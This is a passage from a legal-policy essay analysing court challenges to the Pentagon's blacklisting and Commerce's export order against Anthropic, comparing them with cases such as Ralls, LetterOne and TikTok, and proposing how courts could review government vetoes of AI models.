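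The government replied that it would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused in private. This claim has some basis, because in January Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, which made a conflict likely whether or not Amodei spoke publicly. That conflict explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Trump told agencies with no military role to stop using it or why Hegseth forbade contractors to use it for civilian work.

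### The D.C. Circuit reaches the opposite result

In Washington, Anthropic lost its request for temporary relief on 8 April. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly and held the hearing on 19 May, but then asked for more written arguments and took another 129 days to rule.

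On 25 September, 210 days after the announcements, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas read this to include a developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears beside words such as "sabotage".

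The difference between the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, and the 2018 law is broader. But the constitutional protection of speech is the same under both. Lin's conclusion about motive seems stronger, because Michael's memo listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons for the designation. Katsas, however, was reviewing only the formal exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and the department had a better non-political explanation for that than for the wider bans.

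His treatment of procedure is more worrying for other companies. Hegseth had claimed urgency and skipped the advance notice that the law normally requires. The majority called any error harmless because the department sent its evidence on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply and upheld its decision on 3 June. On that reasoning, an official can punish a company without notice, then repair the omission by considering its objections and rejecting them. Five weeks earlier, the same appeals court had ruled that Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company, should have seen the unclassified evidence before the designation, but the court left the label in place while the department reconsidered.

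On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, since the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. The government said it would appeal against Lin's August ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

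### What Anthropic lost while it waited

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. A partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions. The court evidence supports the claim that Anthropic was harmed but does not establish that figure. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, although by then Lin had blocked the measures.

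Court review therefore worked against the widest measures. Lin's injunction stopped the ban on contractors and the government-wide ban after 34 days, soon enough to prevent most of the loss Anthropic had forecast. It did not get Anthropic back into the Pentagon's supply chain, because Hegseth had also used the 2018 law. An official who can cite two laws can keep a company out even if a court blocks the action taken under one of them.

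### Why no court ruled on the June export order

Lin's first decision came 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had challenged the export order on 12 June, a ruling at the same pace would have come on 29 June, one day before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order. With another seven-day delay, the ruling would have taken effect after the withdrawal. Legion LegalTech, the customer that did sue, filed only a week before the order was withdrawn.

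Anthropic would also have had a much weaker case, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the main statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A judge therefore cannot ask whether an export order was arbitrary or whether the evidence supported it. A company can appeal within the department, normally to the under secretary in charge of export controls. In June the under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, whose superior had signed the order.

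A company can still argue only that the order violates the Constitution or that it goes far beyond what the statute allows. The second argument rarely works. In 2020 the department restricted exports to a Chinese subsidiary of the shirt maker Esquel over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the export law did not cover human rights. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the restriction in 2022 because Esquel had not shown a clear enough violation. Anthropic could have argued that Lutnick had skipped a compulsory interagency review, but it would have faced the same demanding test.

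A free speech claim might have done better. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed an export licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held the licensing rules unconstitutional, partly because they set no firm deadline and allowed no court review. The full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. No higher court has settled whether offering access to an AI model is speech in the same way. A judge might well find that Anthropic was selling a service rather than publishing ideas as Bernstein was.

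### *Ralls* and LetterOne: a hearing but no second opinion

Foreign investors have had a similar experience in court. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. In September President Obama ordered it to sell them within 90 days. Ralls sued. In July 2014, 655 days after the order, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had denied Ralls a fair procedure, including the chance to rebut the unclassified evidence before Obama decided.

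Judges still could not review Obama's finding of a threat, and the ruling left the government free to withhold classified evidence. Ralls saw the unclassified file and replied to it, then settled in 2015 and agreed to sell the wind farms. No court ever considered whether the turbines had endangered the Navy. A similar right to see and answer evidence would still help an AI developer if officials had misunderstood its model, as Michael misunderstood Anthropic's access to Claude, but it would do little against officials who understood the model and wanted to hurt the company.

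British judges can review the substance of a national security order, but they defer heavily to ministers. LetterOne, an investment company founded by Russian billionaires, bought Upp, a regional broadband provider, in January 2021. In December 2022 a minister ordered it to sell Upp under the National Security and Investment Act, because of the risk LetterOne's owners posed to a broadband network. Britain had already sanctioned two of the founders, Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven. LetterOne replied that the two men no longer had any say in the business, and that the government could have protected the network with milder measures.

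The High Court rejected the challenge in November 2024. It held that ministers were better placed than judges to assess the risk and to decide whether milder measures would work. LetterOne had sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 more than a year earlier. The Act gives a company only 28 days to sue but sets no deadline for the court to rule. The case shows how much British judges defer to ministers, but it doesn't show whether they would catch an abuse, because there is no good evidence that the minister acted for political reasons.

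### TikTok: a fast court and a law nobody enforced

The law that threatened to ban TikTok gave judges time to rule before it took effect. ByteDance had 270 days from April 2024 to sell the app's American business. Challenges had to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the law on 6 December. On 18 December, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. It held a hearing on 10 January 2025 and ruled on 17 January, two days before the deadline. The app kept operating while the courts considered the case.

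A delay like this suits a slow danger, such as a foreign government gradually collecting data. It would be useless if a developer were about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a virus. But many disputes over AI models fall in between, and a law could let existing customers keep using a model while a judge considers a ban on new customers.

The case also shows how judges handle mixed motives. TikTok argued that the law was an attack on speech because Congress was worried about what users watched. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it found that Congress would have passed it over Chinese access to data even without that worry. An official who wants to punish a critic can benefit from this approach by also finding a genuine security problem.

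The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well advanced. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement anyway, and no court ever ordered him to enforce the ban. Attorney General Pam Bondi assured companies such as Apple and Google that they would not face penalties for carrying the app. A year after the ruling, investors including Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump, took over most of the app's American business.

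Courts are a poor safeguard against a president who spares an ally, because they seldom intervene when the government declines to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Anyone who sues must also show a concrete injury, which people threatened by a dangerous model usually cannot do until something has gone wrong.

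Congress could make it easier to challenge the secretary's failure to act. A law could require a written decision within, say, ten days of an evaluator's warning, instead of providing that the secretary "may" review a dangerous model. A judge could then order the secretary to decide, but could not order a veto. Congress could also name people who may sue, such as the evaluator who gave the warning. That part of the law would be open to challenge, because judges might find that the evaluator had suffered no injury of its own.

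### Prior court orders in practice

The American government has had to go to court before it could stop a newspaper from publishing secrets. On 15 June 1971 it asked a judge to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The judge granted a temporary order the same day and heard the secret evidence in a closed session. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the government.

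The whole case took 15 days, which shows that courts can handle secret evidence quickly. But the *Times* could not publish during that time, and 15 days is nearly as long as the export order against Anthropic lasted. Requiring a prior court order may save a company little time if judges grant temporary orders whenever officials mention a disaster. The requirement's main benefit is that officials must defend their evidence before a judge at the start and keep defending it to prolong the order.

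In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author said he had used only unclassified sources, but the judge blocked the article because wrongly allowing it might help another country build the bomb. The block lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. The case should partly reassure people who fear that judges would allow the release of a catastrophic model, but it should also worry developers, since an official could exaggerate a danger that a judge would not dare to dismiss.

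### Designing a faster review

The table compares how long companies waited for a ruling. The count starts when the government announced or issued its measure.

| Government measure | Time until a court ruled | The company's position by then |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting of Anthropic, San Francisco case | 27 days for the injunction, 181 for the final ruling | Some business lost before the injunction |
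| Blacklisting of Anthropic, Washington case | 40 days for the refusal of temporary relief, 210 for the ruling | Still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Export order against Anthropic | No ruling | Order withdrawn after 18 days |
| Italian conditions on UniCredit's takeover bid | 85 days | Bid withdrawn ten days after the ruling |
| Order against Ralls | 655 days | Settled the next year and agreed to sell |
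| Order against LetterOne | About 23 months | Business already sold |
| TikTok law | Two days before the ban began | Still operating |

A law on AI vetoes should set a deadline for the judge as well as the company, and it must say what happens if the judge misses it. Under the Dodd-Frank Act's rule for failing financial companies, the government wins if the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours. That would be a bad default for a veto over a model, because a judge facing hundreds of pages of technical evidence might run out of time. A better rule would let an emergency order take effect at once but make it expire after about seven days unless a judge found that the government would probably prove its case. The judge could have another 30 days for a full decision.

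Seven days is demanding but not unrealistic. Federal judges often rule on temporary orders within days, and federal court rules normally limit a temporary order made without hearing the other side to 14 days. The law could also let the judge extend the emergency order once, for a few days, if the developer withheld information about the model.

Temporary relief can be partial. A judge could let a developer keep serving hospitals and banks while blocking a risky feature, much as Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 before he lifted the June order. Congress could also tell judges to count a lost launch as serious harm. Otherwise they may treat it as a purely financial loss, as the D.C. Circuit did in April, even though a developer usually cannot sue the government for lost profits afterwards.

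Secret evidence is a smaller obstacle to court review than it seems. Federal judges can see classified material without a security clearance. The company's lawyers do need one, and clearing them can take months, so a court could keep a list of lawyers who already have clearance. Britain uses special advocates, who argue for the excluded party but generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with that party once they have seen it. That is a serious handicap in a dispute over a model, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who can explain a strange test result. Judges would probably benefit more from their own technical experts than from special advocates. The government put its entire file on the Anthropic designation on the public docket, so the need for secrecy does not explain why it gave the company no warning.

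### What the government should have to prove

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 5,000, which is a strong reason to delay the model's release. But if the government had to prove in court that an attack would probably happen, it would lose, because the chance is only 5 per cent. The government should instead have to prove that the risk exceeds a level set by Congress. If that level were 1 per cent, the judge would decide whether the evidence made it more likely than not that the risk was above 1 per cent.

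Judges would struggle to estimate such a percentage, and experts would disagree about it. A capability might be easier to prove in a controlled test, such as whether novices with the model completed the main steps of making a virus much more often than novices without it. The government should have to provide this evidence because it is restricting the developer. A developer that refuses to allow the test should not be able to complain that the evidence is missing.

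### Proving motive when officials are careful

Anthropic won in San Francisco partly because Trump and Hegseth said so much in public. Lin contrasted the case with an earlier one, in which federal employees' unions challenged an order by Trump and lost. The unions had pointed to hostile remarks in talking points that accompanied the order, but the order itself contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate security purpose. Officials can learn from the two cases to keep their anger out of official documents.

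Officials would find the other evidence harder to hide than the insults. Even without the insults, Lin would have had the late memo, the changing explanations, the wrong official's signature and the contract talks that continued after the designation. These would probably have been enough to cancel the designation under the 2010 law. They might not have been enough to prove retaliation for speech, which Anthropic failed to prove in Washington even with the insults.

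A patient official could avoid most of these mistakes by ordering tests, waiting for a real flaw in a critic's model and then writing a sober memo about it. The only evidence of the official's motive might be in private messages, and judges reviewing an agency's decision normally look only at the agency's own file unless there are already signs of bad faith. Lin admitted Michael's "very close" email under that exception.

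The law could instead let a company win by showing unequal treatment. If the government blocked its model and left an equally dangerous one on sale, officials would have to justify the difference, whatever their motive. Anthropic's framework proposes a rule of this kind. The rule would catch even officials who carefully hid a political motive, and honest officials could comply by testing both models. The judge would have to see both sets of test results. If no comparable model existed, as may happen when a company is well ahead of its competitors, the court would have to rely on evidence of motive.
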